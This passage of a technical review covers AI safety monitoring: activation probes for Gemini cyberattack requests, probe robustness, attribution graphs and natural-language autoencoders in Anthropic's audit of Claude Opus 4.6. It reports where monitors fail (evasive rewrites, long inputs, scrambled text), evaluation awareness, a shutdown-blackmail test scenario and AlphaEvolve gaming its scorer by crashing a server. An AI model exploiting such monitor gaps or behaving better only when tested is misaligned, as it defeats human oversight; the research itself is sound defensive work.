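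The monitors trained on original conversations reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, depending on the model. They reached 0.95 to 0.97 with the exact words in a different format, and 0.87 to 0.91 with paraphrases. Across this task and a second one, in which an agent reviews code changes, the original activations beat the best alternative by at most 0.014. Having the exact wording therefore improved the monitor much more than having the exact run. The original activations helped more when paraphrasing the message changed how the model responded to the hint, which is also when a monitor working from a reworded transcript is most likely to be wrong.

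For live monitoring, this small difference hardly matters. Each altered version required another pass through the same large model, which would roughly double the computing, so the original activations take the least computing to obtain. The result is more useful for later investigations. A company could store conversations as text, which takes a few bytes per token, and recompute activations only for the few it wants to examine. Oldfield and colleagues obtained their "original" activations this way, by replaying the exact tokens, and the results were nearly identical to those from the live run.

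Every version went through the model under study, so the experiment does not show whether a small model could replace it. In principle, some text-based monitor can always do as well as one that reads activations. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* argues that if activations are a fixed function of text that the monitor also receives, they contain no information that the text lacks. But the proof allows the text monitor unlimited compute, including enough to reproduce the large model's entire forward pass. In practice, a small model may be unable to do the computation that the large model has already done.

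Anthropic's results suggest that a small model can do this work when the question is about the text itself. A separate classifier 2% of the model's size came close to the best probes at spotting requests about biological weapons, so the probe's main advantage there was that it needed less compute. Predicting what a particular model will do seems to depend more on that model's activations. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* tested whether a probe could predict that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model would refuse a request before the model had written anything. With the threshold set to allow at most 5% false alarms, the probe caught 72% of refusals, while a text-based monitor caught 61%, even with forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter model. The probe had no advantage in predicting whether an agent would carry out malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. At the same threshold setting,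 the probe and the text-based monitor each caught only 2 of 38 cases.

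## What it takes to make a probe reliable: Google DeepMind's Gemini probes

Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier. Most of the effort therefore goes into collecting examples, finding a design that stays accurate on real traffic, and repeating part of the process for each new model. Kramár and colleagues describe how they did this work for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026). They tested the probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the misuse probes that Google runs in public versions of Gemini.

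The probes examine users' prompts, not Gemini's replies. Requests for help with cyberattacks are hard to detect because security professionals ask many of the same questions as criminals, and both groups' questions resemble ordinary programming requests, which are far more common.

### Collecting the examples

The training set has only 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 ordinary prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks, which begin harmlessly and become malicious over several exchanges. Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled the short attacks. They also assembled harmless look-alikes, such as requests to explain how a well-known breach happened or to check code for vulnerabilities. The team generated the multi-turn conversations artificially, including some that discuss security throughout but never turn malicious.

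Testing took much more data than training. The team used 33,132 ordinary short prompts to measure false alarms, because a probe that wrongly flags 0.1% of prompts would raise only about three false alarms in a sample of 3,000, too few to estimate the rate well. These prompts came from a different Google product than the training prompts, so the test shows whether a probe works on traffic it was not trained on.

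Gemini accepts inputs of about a million tokens, so the team also had to build very long test prompts. They took short requests, had Gemini recall public code repositories on related subjects, and filled the rest of the prompt with that code. The harmless versions averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attack versions, the harmful request came at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository. The team discarded 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because they reused requests from the training data, leaving 436. The published error rates are consistent with a final test set of 231 attacks, in which each missed attack changes the error rate by 0.4 percentage points.

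### Weighing false alarms against missed attacks

Lowering a probe's threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. Kramár and colleagues chose each threshold on a separate set of short prompts, by minimising

*weighted error = sum of (weight × error rate) / sum of weights*

False alarms on ordinary prompts have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on look-alikes 2. Attacks are very rare, so a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as a miss. Suppose 100 out of a million short prompts are attacks. At the paper's error rates, the probe the team selected would catch 91 of them and wrongly flag about 7,000 ordinary prompts.

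The team had originally given missed attacks a weight of 1. With that weight, the same design flagged only 0.2% of ordinary prompts, or about 2,100 in this example, but it caught 83 attacks instead of 91 and missed 39% of multi-turn attacks instead of 26%. The team considered this too many misses and raised the weight to 5. Choosing the weight required a judgment about how much harm a missed attack does and how much annoyance a developer will accept.

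Giving look-alikes a low weight also means accepting more false alarms for people who ask harmless security questions. The selected probe flags 6.7% of those questions, nearly ten times its rate on ordinary prompts.

The published totals penalise false alarms even more heavily than the stated weights suggest. They match the individual error rates only if each of the five attack test sets has a weight of 2. With that weight, one percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts counts 25 times as much as one point of misses in a single attack set.

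### Why standard designs fail on long inputs

The table gives error rates for three probes trained only on short examples and for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier.

| Test set | Mean-pooled linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
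| Short look-alikes | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Multi-turn look-alikes | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten to avoid detection | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
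| **Weighted error** | 6.2% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The linear probe missed 99% of long attacks and the attention probe missed 88%, although both caught most short ones. The linear probe failed because it averages scores across all tokens. Suppose a 900,000-token prompt contains a harmful request of 100 tokens that score 3 each, and every other token scores −1. The average is −0.9996, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

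Attention pooling does only slightly better in this example. If *q·y* (the product that sets a token's weight) is 5 for the harmful tokens and 0 for the rest, each harmful token counts 148 times as much as an ordinary one. That would be enough in a text of a few hundred tokens. Here, there are 899,900 ordinary tokens, so the 100 harmful ones receive only 1.6% of the total weight and the prompt scores −0.94. The probe would need a *q·y* of about 9 to give the harmful tokens half the weight, and it never learns to produce a value that high from short examples.

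### Scoring short windows

The team's solution was to stop combining the whole prompt into one average. All of its new designs first pass each token's activation through a small MLP, which produces a shorter list *y*. The simplest, MultiMax, then takes the highest score at any token:

*prompt score = sum over heads of the highest value of v·y at any token*

A head is one learned list *v*, and the probe usually has ten heads. A harmful request keeps its full score no matter how much harmless text surrounds it.

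The selected probe takes an attention-weighted average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest. For the window ending at token *t*,

*window score = sum of (a × v·y) / sum of a, over the ten tokens ending at t*

*prompt score = highest window score*

where *a* = exp(*q·y*) is the token's attention weight. The division by the sum of *a* makes the ten weights add up to 1 within each window, so the other 899,990 tokens have no effect on it. In the example, any window inside the harmful request scores 3.

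Independent evidence supports the dilution explanation. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares pooling methods for detecting false statements in long answers. On the model Mistral-Nemo, max pooling beat mean pooling by 8.1 AUROC points when answers averaged 237 tokens and by 12.1 points when they averaged 922.

However, a probe that takes a maximum is more likely to raise a false alarm on a longer prompt. If each of 900,000 windows independently had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, 59% of harmless prompts would trigger an alarm. Real windows overlap, which lowers the figure, but the tested probes still raised many false alarms. A MultiMax probe with 20 heads caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. Anthropic's method of taking the highest moving average missed only 1.7% of long attacks but flagged 13.6% of ordinary long prompts.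 The team had set all these thresholds on short prompts, which have far fewer windows that could trigger a false alarm.

The selected design keeps false alarms on long prompts to 1.2%, but a single harmless word can still cause one. Suppose the word scores 4 with a *q·y* of 5, and the nine tokens around it score −1 with a *q·y* of 0. The window scores 3.7, higher than the real attack. Harmless conversations in which biologists and chemists use technical terms can also trigger false alarms, which *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) attributes to this kind of reliance on a few tokens. The paper's alternative averages the eight highest-scoring windows and penalises uneven scores in harmless training conversations. The paper reports that this method caught 36% more attacks than comparable probes at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

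### What training on long inputs costs

As an alternative, Kramár and colleagues trained an ordinary attention probe on long prompts. It missed 1.3% of long attacks and had a weighted error of 2.4%, slightly better than the selected probe's 2.6%, but training cost 22 times as much.

Training on long prompts requires extra resources to move data. Google does not publish Gemini's width, but in a model with 8,192 numbers per token at each layer, stored at two bytes each, one layer's activations for a 900,000-token prompt take up about 15 gigabytes. If the 3,175 short training examples average 500 tokens, their activations take up 26 gigabytes in total, less than those of two long prompts. The short examples fit in the memory of a small group of Google's TPU chips, so the training program can load them once and reuse them for all 1,000 steps. Long prompts do not fit, so the program has to keep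 swapping them in and out. The team had to write its own loading software, which increased chip utilization about fivefold.

A better pooling method therefore provided most of the benefit of training on long prompts. This is the study's clearest example of a design saving money on data and computing. The team still needed long prompts for testing, because without them it could not have discovered the failure or checked the fix.

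### Choosing among thousands of designs

A probe's result depends partly on its seed, the number that determines its random starting weights. Kramár and colleagues trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the seed that gave the lowest weighted error on the validation prompts. Compared with a typical seed, this lowered the error on the test prompts by a median of only 0.3 percentage points, while replacing the mean-pooled linear probe with the best design lowered it by 3.9 points. Trying many seeds is worthwhile mainly because each run takes so little compute.

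The team also automated the search for probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, building on the versions that score best. AlphaEvolve started from an attention probe and produced and tested about 2,500 designs. It found maximum-based pooling without anyone suggesting it, and the final version closed about half the gap between the original probe and a perfect one.

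In the final comparison, AlphaEvolve's best design had a weighted error of 2.5%, statistically indistinguishable from the selected probe's 2.6%. The candidate designs were trained on short inputs, but the search used some long prompts to score them, so long inputs still influenced which design it selected.

The search replaced some of the work of inventing designs with the work of writing a test that cannot be gamed, and people still had to supervise it closely. Some early improvements came from lucky seeds, so the team averaged several runs per design. When they used AlphaEvolve on a different problem, it scored well by crashing the server, because the scoring program counted a missing answer as a success. They recommend starting with a small run, checking it against measures that the search does not optimise, and fixing any problems before a larger run.

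Searching through thousands of designs is practical only if the activations are easy to reuse. The team saved them to disk once and trained each new probe from the saved copy, on far fewer chips than Gemini needs. Anthropic's team reran the model instead. Kramár and colleagues attribute this difference to Anthropic's probes reading every layer, while their own read only one. Saving every layer of an 80-layer model would increase the 26 gigabytes in the earlier example to about 2 terabytes, which every new design would have to load again. Using a single layer makes it much easier to experiment with the rest of the design. It may also lose some accuracy, but the team did not test all-layer probes on Gemini.

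### The errors that remain

The team's cascade uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge only the prompts that the probe is unsure about. This had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, which implies that Flash judged roughly 2% of the prompts. For the setting with the lowest error, the paper gives Flash's share as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. Sending more prompts to Flash beyond a certain point made the results worse, because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong. However, the margins of error overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

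On its own, the selected probe still misses about one in twelve short attacks and a quarter of multi-turn attacks. The 41 multi-turn training examples may be too few, although the team did not test whether more would help. Flash misses half as many multi-turn attacks, but it flags nearly twice as many harmless conversations about security.

Better pooling fixed a failure that ordinary long prompts would have caused every day, but it did not make the probe secure against deliberate evasion, which is a bigger problem. The selected probe missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten to avoid detection, and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues state that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, and they cite research suggesting that it may be impossible to prevent this entirely.

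### Moving a probe to a new model

When a new version of Gemini is released, the labels on the prompts stay valid. The pooling method probably carries over too, since AlphaEvolve's designs were again among the best on a set of ordinary classification tasks with Gemma 2 9B, with a median AUROC of 0.975. The plain attention probe did equally well there because the test examples resembled the training ones and were not unusually long. The team still has to collect new activations, retrain the probes, reset the thresholds and repeat the tests. It also has to remake the rewritten attacks, because it counted an attack only if Gemini's own answer was harmful, and a new model may answer differently.

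Even a modest update to a model can make a probe less accurate. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* reports tests of frozen linear probes on two models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, after 12 kinds of update. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 2% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, caused a drop that large in 43–54% of cases, depending on the method. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, and probes for refusals were the least.

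The information was usually still present, but in a different direction. New probes trained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. An easier repair needs no labels. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new versions, fits a formula that converts the new activations into the old ones, and applies the original probe to the result. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it. Regaining half of the lost AUROC counted as a repair, which is a lenient standard, but typical recovery was close to complete. The experiments covered only updates that leave the architecture unchanged.

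A model with a different architecture may have activations of a different width, so the old probe cannot even take them as input. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, an October 2026 paper from Qualcomm, describes a way round this. A researcher picks a few hundred texts, called anchors, and runs them through both models. Each new text is then described by its angle to every anchor:

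*angle = arccos(u·a / (‖u‖ × ‖a‖))*

Here *u* is the text's activations from all layers joined into one list, and *a* is the same for an anchor. With 300 anchors, every text becomes a list of 300 angles, regardless of the model's width. If a second model had the same activations in a different order, an ordinary probe trained on the first model would fail on it, but the angles would be the same. The researcher trains a probe on the angles from one model and uses it unchanged on the other.

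Transferred probes kept between 85% and 99% of their above-chance performance across tasks. (Chance is an AUROC of 0.50, so a probe that scores 0.90 on its own model and 0.84 after transfer has kept 0.34 of 0.40, or 85%.) On one set of exam questions, a probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.948 on a Llama model with 70 billion, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the larger model. If this were true in general, developers could do most of their labelled experiments on small models.

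Transfer isn't yet reliable enough for that. A probe that predicts whether a mathematics answer will be correct scored 0.52, barely above chance, after transfer to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model scored 0.79. The model's activations contained the information, but the transferred probe failed to detect it, and a developer without labelled examples would have no direct way to notice. Safety probes lost the most performance on average, and the losses were larger at a fixed false-alarm rate of 10%, which is already far too high for a product like Gemini. The experiments also didn't test very long inputs or multi-turn conversations, both of which caused the Gemini team a lot of trouble. Transfer could provide a first version of a probe for a new model, but developers would still have to test it on that model with labelled data.

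### Whether the same prompt gets the same verdict

A probe's input can change slightly even when the model does not. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Servers process several prompts together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers.

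*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how changing the batch size and number format affected 768 probes for three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. When the probes read the last token of the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed. This is reassuring for probes like Gemini's that monitor only the input.

Probes that read the model's answer were less stable. By the twentieth generated token, 2.8% of verdicts changed, mostly because the answers differed. A tiny rounding difference can decide which of two nearly equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. Where the generated text differed, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.15% where it matched. Overall accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points because about as many verdicts changed in one direction as in the other. A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed most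 of the changes.

Number formats can also cause outright failure. In the 16-bit format fp16, some of Gemma-3-4B's activations became too large to represent, and most of the recorded values were unusable. A developer can easily detect that, but borderline verdicts are harder to deal with. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive than those tested here, because they have to work at low false-alarm rates on harder material than film reviews and spam. The experiments also used batches of at most 16 texts, and rounding may differ in the larger batches that commercial servers use.

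## Human hours per prompt: attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku and automated readers

Software can act on a probe's score without anyone looking at it, but a person has to study a circuit diagram before it is of any use. Researchers seldom report how long that takes, but Anthropic's interpretability team gave estimates when it published two papers together in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a way to diagram how a model produces a single token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

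### Building an attribution graph

Attribution patching can establish that an MLP block matters to an answer, but not what the block computes. Ameisen and colleagues make the MLP blocks more readable by training a cross-layer transcoder to imitate them. At each layer, it converts the residual stream *x* into a list of feature strengths *a*, most of them zero. It then approximates the output of the MLP block at layer *l* by adding up contributions from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

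*a(l) = σ(W_enc(l)·x(l))*

*approximate MLP output at layer l = W(1→l)·a(1) + W(2→l)·a(2) + … + W(l→l)·a(l)*

The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active at a typical token. Anthropic does not say how much compute it took to train, but Ameisen and colleagues estimate the compute needed for similar transcoders on Google's open models. Training a transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B takes about 210 hours on an Nvidia H100 GPU, and training one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B takes about 3,844. The second estimate is 18 times the first, mostly because that transcoder has more features and trains on three times as much text. The larger model accounts for the remaining factor of about 2.4.

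The researchers then run the model with the transcoder in place of its MLP blocks. On a small 18-layer research model, this replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. (The test left out tokens that the original predicted with high confidence, which would have been easier to match.)

The replacement model alone is too unreliable to explain a specific answer. For each prompt, the researchers add error nodes, which supply the part of the MLP output that the transcoder missed, and fix the attention weights at their values from the original run. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

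With the attention weights fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum over earlier features, and researchers can divide up the credit exactly:

*influence of feature s on feature t = strength of s × weight from s to t*

Take the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" receives these inputs (the numbers are invented):

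| Source | Strength × weight | Influence | Share of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4 × 0.5 | 2.0 | 50% |
| "Say a capital" feature | 3 × 0.4 | 1.2 | 30% |
| "Dallas" feature | 2 × 0.1 | 0.2 | 5% |
| Error node | – | 0.6 | 15% |

"Dallas" has a direct share of only 5%. But if it also supplies 80% of the input to "Texas", it has an indirect share of 0.8 × 50% = 40%, for a total of 45%. Ameisen and colleagues compute such totals for every pair of nodes at once. If *A* is the table of all direct shares, the total over paths of every length is

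*B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I*

where *I* is the identity matrix. One matrix calculation thus replaces a search through individual paths.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the software then prunes it. By default, it keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Ameisen and colleagues compare several pruning settings on one prompt that ends in an acronym. Their completeness score measures how much of the important nodes' input the remaining features account for.

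| Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 55 nodes to 236 gives a reader more than four times as many nodes to study and raises completeness by 17 points. Many pruned graphs are larger than any of these, with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

A researcher does the last step by hand, reading examples of text that activate each feature, labeling the feature, and grouping features that play the same role on this prompt. In Ameisen and colleagues' acronym example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but the acronym depends only on the word starting with D. The team tried to automate the grouping by clustering and found no method that covered all the cases. It also had software that suggests labels, but generally found human labels more reliable.

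### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues grouped the features for the Dallas prompt. In the resulting graph, the main route ran from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin", and a second route ran from the word "capital" through "say a capital" to "say Austin". The graph also contained a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a memorised association.

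A graph describes the replacement model, so the team had to test this account on Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. In the most convincing test, the team suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". The team had fixed its labels and groups before running these tests, so it could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

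The tests support a coarse account whose units are whole groups of features. Ameisen and colleagues also checked individual features on the 18-layer model. The influence a graph assigned between two features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect that removing one had on the other. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after an intervention but got much worse over many layers.

### Reading a thousand prompts

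Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained reader can often spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours. Follow-up experiments take more time. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, estimates a few hours of effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. The two estimates are compatible if the longer one includes some of the follow-up experiments. Neither comes from a timed study, and both describe people who helped build the tools.

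A thousand prompts would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours at one to two hours each, or 3,000 hours at three hours each. One person working 1,800 hours a year would need about seven to 20 months.

Much of this time would produce little, because Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If the unsuccessful prompts took as long as the others, the total would average 4 to 12 hours for each of the 250 successes. An experienced reader might give up on bad graphs early. If every failure took ten minutes and every success took one to two hours, the total would fall to 375–625 hours. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that a reader can recognise a hopeless graph in ten minutes.

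A graph also explains only one output token. Explaining every token of a 500-token answer separately would take 500 to 1,000 hours, although neighbouring graphs would have a lot in common. In practice, researchers pick the token they think is interesting, such as "Austin" in the Dallas example. The choice is much less obvious in a long answer that contains a subtle deception.

Neither paper measures how reading time changes with model size. The number of active features per token is a rough proxy, since each one is a possible node. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 235, compared with 88 for the 18-layer model, and still reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. But the team partly controls this number through its training settings. The length of the text and the complexity of the behaviour may well affect reading time more than the number of parameters does.

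Researchers can save some reading time by using more compute. Separate transcoders for each layer have far fewer weights per feature than a cross-layer transcoder, but they tend to represent the same concept as a chain of nearly identical features in successive layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder replaced with features in the first layer. In two graphs of one prompt about capital cities, the average path was 3.7 steps long with separate transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder. But the shorter graph may be less faithful. In the Copenhagen example, the separate transcoders had Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other over several layers, and if the original model does the same, the cross-layer graph hides it.

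Better software has also made graphs easier to produce. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that generates attribution graphs for popular open-weight models, with an interactive viewer hosted by Neuronpedia. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since used Neuronpedia to publish replications and extensions. The library saves other teams from building the tools themselves, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much reading time it saves per graph.

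### Why most prompts resist

Some of the failed prompts would remain unexplained even with more reading time, because their graphs leave out the relevant computation. The method fixes the attention weights, so a graph can show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature active on the correct option, but it didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. Lieberum and colleagues had faced a similar question with Chinchilla, where attention heads selected the right letter, and had to study those heads directly.

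Error nodes cause a different failure. Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Presumably the transcoder's training data contained little text like this. Attackers often use unusual text to get past safeguards, so the method may be weakest on some of the prompts that a safety team most wants to understand.

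A graph also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. Haiku has features that promote declining to answer. When a prompt mentions Michael Jordan, features for familiar names suppress those features, and Haiku answers. The researchers found this by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about the invented "Michael Batkin", but they had to suspect the mechanism before they could choose that comparison.

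In *On optimism for interpretability*, Goodfire takes a more hopeful view of the field, citing the interpretable circuits and meaningful structure that researchers have already found in language and image models. These findings are good reasons to continue the research, but they are weak evidence about how much of a model people can understand, because researchers publish the cases that worked. Lindsey and colleagues call their own examples a biased sample. They also warn that an audit with their method would very likely miss important safety-relevant computation, so finding nothing should only slightly reduce suspicion of a model.

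### Early attempts to automate the reading

Language models can read much faster than people and work in parallel. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations for all 307,200 neurons in the MLP blocks of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read short texts marked with a neuron's activation on each token, then proposed an explanation such as "references to films". A second run of GPT-4 received only the explanation and predicted the neuron's activations on other text. Each explanation's score measured how well the predicted activations matched the real ones, with 1 for a perfect match.

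Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, received explanations that scored at least 0.8. Most explanations scored poorly, possibly because GPT-4 wrote a bad explanation, made bad predictions from a good one, or was given a neuron that responds to many unrelated things and has no short description. Later researchers turned to transcoders and sparse autoencoders partly because of this last problem.

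A neuron or feature needs only one label, which people can reuse on every prompt, so the amount of labelling work is predictable even for Haiku's 30 million features. Once the features in an attribution graph are labelled, someone still has to decide which of them play the same role on that prompt and what the whole graph means.

### Putting an activation into words

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a new method as a response to the complexity of what earlier tools produce. In the technical paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in ordinary sentences and another to rebuild the activation from those sentences. OpenAI's scoring method used a similar idea, that a good explanation should let a second model recover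 the original numbers, but it explained one neuron's behaviour across many texts, while the new method explains the whole activation at one token.

Both models start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives the activation in place of one word in a fixed prompt and writes a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs. Training minimises the squared difference between the original activation *h* and the rebuilt one *ĥ*, and the team reports accuracy as the fraction of variance explained:

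*FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − mean activation‖²)*

If guessing the mean activation every time gives an average error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70.

The verbaliser produces nonsense at first because it has never received an activation as input, so the team began by training both models on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. This brought the FVE to 0.3–0.4. The team then used reinforcement learning, in which the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation and earns more reward for those that let the reconstructor rebuild it more accurately. The finished autoencoders reached an FVE of 0.6–0.8.

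This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. The two models could in principle develop a private code, and in some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE rose. To look for hidden codes in the finished versions, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The FVE dropped only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

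The team also tested whether the descriptions are related to what a model does next. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Haiku plans a rhyme before it starts the line. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" became active at the line break. For Claude Opus 4.6, the verbaliser's description at that position also mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to refer to a mouse, fed both versions to the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. When the intervention was strong enough, Opus stopped ending the poem with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house" instead. The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some of the poems were incoherent.

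### Auditing Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the autoencoders in its safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case where the model replied in Russian, the descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected the cause was training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

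In another case, the researchers gave Opus an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and rigged its calculation tool to return 492. Opus answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The autoencoder's descriptions quickly suggested a hypothesis, that Opus had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer. The researchers tested this with an attribution graph, a slower method, and the result supported it. The graph contained features for numbers ending in 91 at the original problem, and the model attended to them more strongly than to the tool's result. References to deception appeared only at the token where Opus gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

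The audit's most important use of the method was to look for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. For each transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses and generated a description for each. They flagged the transcript if another model found that at least one description referred to an evaluation.

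They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, Opus never wrote that it might be taking a test. As a control, they ran the same procedure on 50 transcripts of ordinary internal coding work and flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations. The control matters because, under this rule, a checker that wrongly flagged one description in 1,000 would flag about 5% of all transcripts.

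Because nobody can check these results against the model's true beliefs, the team tested whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It rose when they pushed Opus's activations towards a direction associated with being tested and fell when they pushed the other way. When they rewrote the evaluation prompts to be more realistic, it fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations they tried, though several differences were within noise. This is good evidence that the descriptions contain information about evaluation awareness. The percentages themselves mean little because they depend on how many tokens the team sampled. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using them only for comparisons, and note that a linear probe might also detect this kind of awareness.

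### Five hundred tokens for every activation

Reinforcement learning for an autoencoder on Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. That figure excludes the initial training on summaries, and the autoencoder reads only one layer. At the same rate, covering all 62 layers would take about 36,000 GPU-hours.

Running the autoencoder also takes a lot of computing, because the verbaliser is as large as the model under study and writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing every token at a single layer therefore takes roughly 500 times as much computing as processing the original text. For a 70-billion-parameter model, that is about four billion times what a linear probe needs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to run the method on every token of a large training run, and impractical even for a single transcript of more than about 10,000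 tokens.

A transcript of that length would produce 5 million tokens of description, or about 3.75 million words, which would take 250 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even the 50 descriptions the team sampled per transcript would take a person about 75 minutes to read, similar to the time for one attribution graph, so the team used a second model to check them. The researchers still had to write that model's instructions. They also graded 186 descriptions by hand to check its grades, which matched theirs in 97% of cases.

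Researchers cannot describe everything, so they again have to choose where to look. In a model with 80 layers, a 10,000-token transcript has 800,000 monitoring points, and the team's procedure would examine 50 of them. Random sampling can easily miss a brief signal. In one evaluation, Opus had the opportunity to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. The autoencoder detected suspicion of a test less often than the model stated it in writing. The written statement was a small part of a response thousands of tokens long, and even the descriptions of adjacent tokens did not mention a test.

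If the signal were present at 40 of 4,000 tokens, 50 random samples would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of them:

*1 − (1 − 40/4,000)^50 ≈ 0.39*

If it were present at only one token out of 4,000, the chance would be 1.25%. Lindsey and colleagues found such a case in Haiku, whose rhyme-planning features were active only at the line break. Steering them at any other token had no effect on the rhyme.

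Researchers can improve on random sampling by favoring line breaks, punctuation marks, and the tokens that mark the start of the model's turn, where Lindsey and colleagues often found important information. A probe that takes little compute could also screen every token first, as in a cascade, but only for something researchers had already thought to label.

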